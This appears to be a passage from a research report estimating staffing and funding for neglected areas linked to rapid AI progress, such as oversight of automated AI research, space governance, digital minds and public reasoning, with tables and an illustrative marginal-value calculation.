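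A narrow count is hardest for public reasoning, because the teams that measure how well chatbots persuade people study present models with methods that would also work on stronger ones. Fewer people build tools such as reliability records. The Future of Life Foundation has offered a fellowship on AI tools for reasoning, and Forethought reports that its research informed the call for applicants.

The table gives the narrow count where one exists, and the nearest substitute where it doesn't.

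| Area | Who | Staff | Money | Open posts | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Britain's AI Security Institute | About 100, on all its subjects | About $80–90 million a year | Unknown | May–November 2026: The Star, Transformer, ABC News |
| Automated AI research | CAISSI | About 20 to 33, on all its subjects (estimated) | $10 million a year | None | July–November 2026: Transformer, NIST, ABC News |
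| Automated AI research | Specialists in technical verification, worldwide | Barely 50 | Unknown | Unknown | August 2026: IFP |
| Automated industry | Authors at Forethought, Epoch AI and Coefficient Giving | Five, probably none full-time | No known dedicated budget | None known | 2025–2026: their studies |
| Digital minds | Anthropic, Eleos and academics | A few dozen | Unknown | Unknown | Early 2024: 80,000 Hours |
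| Public reasoning | Academic teams and a fellowship | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2025–2026: their studies |
| Space | Forethought's fellowship | 4 to 5 for six months | Presumably within Forethought's $4.1–5.1 million | None specific to space | 2025–2026: Forethought |

Forethought's hiring shows how loosely people in this field divide the work. It expected to hire at least three researchers from a round in late 2025. Forethought's *Expression of interest*, a form with no deadline, mentions roles it might fill later, including a chief of staff, research managers and engineers to automate its research. None of these roles is tied to a particular area.

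### How a broad count changes the answer

On a broad count, many people work on these questions. Duke University's Reporters' Lab counted more than 400 active fact-checking projects in 2025. The UN's space committee has 110 member governments, so even two officials in each would make 220 people. Automated industry has almost nobody on the narrow count, but it might be the largest field on the broad one, which would include robotics engineers, factory inspectors and the officials who review imports of Chinese robots.

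However, few of these people assume very fast AI progress. A fact-checker may spend the day on one politician's speech, and a space lawyer may spend it on an insurance contract. Some of their work would still be valuable in an intelligence explosion, so a fairer measure would multiply each field's size by the share of its work that would still matter. The table shows this calculation for two fields of invented sizes.

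| Share of work that would still matter | 1,000 space lawyers and officials | 10,000 people working on misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Equivalent to 1 person | Equivalent to 10 people |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |

The result depends almost entirely on a share that nobody has measured. For space, that share might be fairly high among the few delegates in Vienna drafting principles on mining, because their wording could affect who owns the asteroids. It would be close to zero for most commercial space lawyers. For misinformation, experiments on how AI changes people's beliefs would stay useful much longer than a correction of last week's rumour.

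The broad count can also mislead for automated AI research. Signing the July letter on pacing took a minute, and many of the employees who signed it work on making AI more capable. METR's assessment of Anthropic took only about half a year of one person's work.

These numbers matter for anyone deciding where to work or donate. Suppose one field has five people and another has 200, and each doubling of the number of people adds the same value. The sixth person in the small field then adds about 37 times as much as the 201st in the large one. If a 90% chance of timely help from AI cut the value of work in the small field by nine-tenths and left the large field unaffected, the sixth person would still add nearly four times as much. Both comparisons assume that the two topics are equally important and that a newcomer could make progress on either. The second assumption is doubtful when nobody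 knows what progress would look like. A commenter on Forethought's donation page asked what independently verifiable outcomes would show that its research was working, which is a fair question for all of these fields.

### Which areas filled up in 2026

Of these questions, automated AI research drew the most new work, but the number of proposals grew much faster than the number of staff. There was little legislation on the subject at the start of the year. Several bills, the employees' letter, a think tank's 23 recommendations and METR's assessment followed. Britain promised its institute more money, while the American institute lost two directors and stopped publishing. If Congress passed one of the stricter bills now, the government's main testing centre would have at most a few dozen specialists to help carry it out.

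More people now work on some questions about space governance. Orbital data centres get serious attention because SpaceX's application for a million satellites gave regulators, astronomers and AI policy writers a concrete plan to argue about. Work on claims to asteroids and missions to other stars is still left to a handful of people and to UN talks that few AI researchers follow.

Legislators in several states considered bills on digital minds, but mainly to deny AI systems personhood. Such bills don't add anyone who can test whether an AI system has interests. Research on AI persuasion grew quickly, with experiments on tens of thousands of people, while much less work went into tools that might help people reason.

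The number of people working on automated industry barely grew on the narrow count. Binder's series and Epoch AI's study of robot production made the subject much easier to analyse, and the US government acted on foreign robots for security reasons. But few people, if any, have the job of advising a government on what to do if its own factories started doubling every year.
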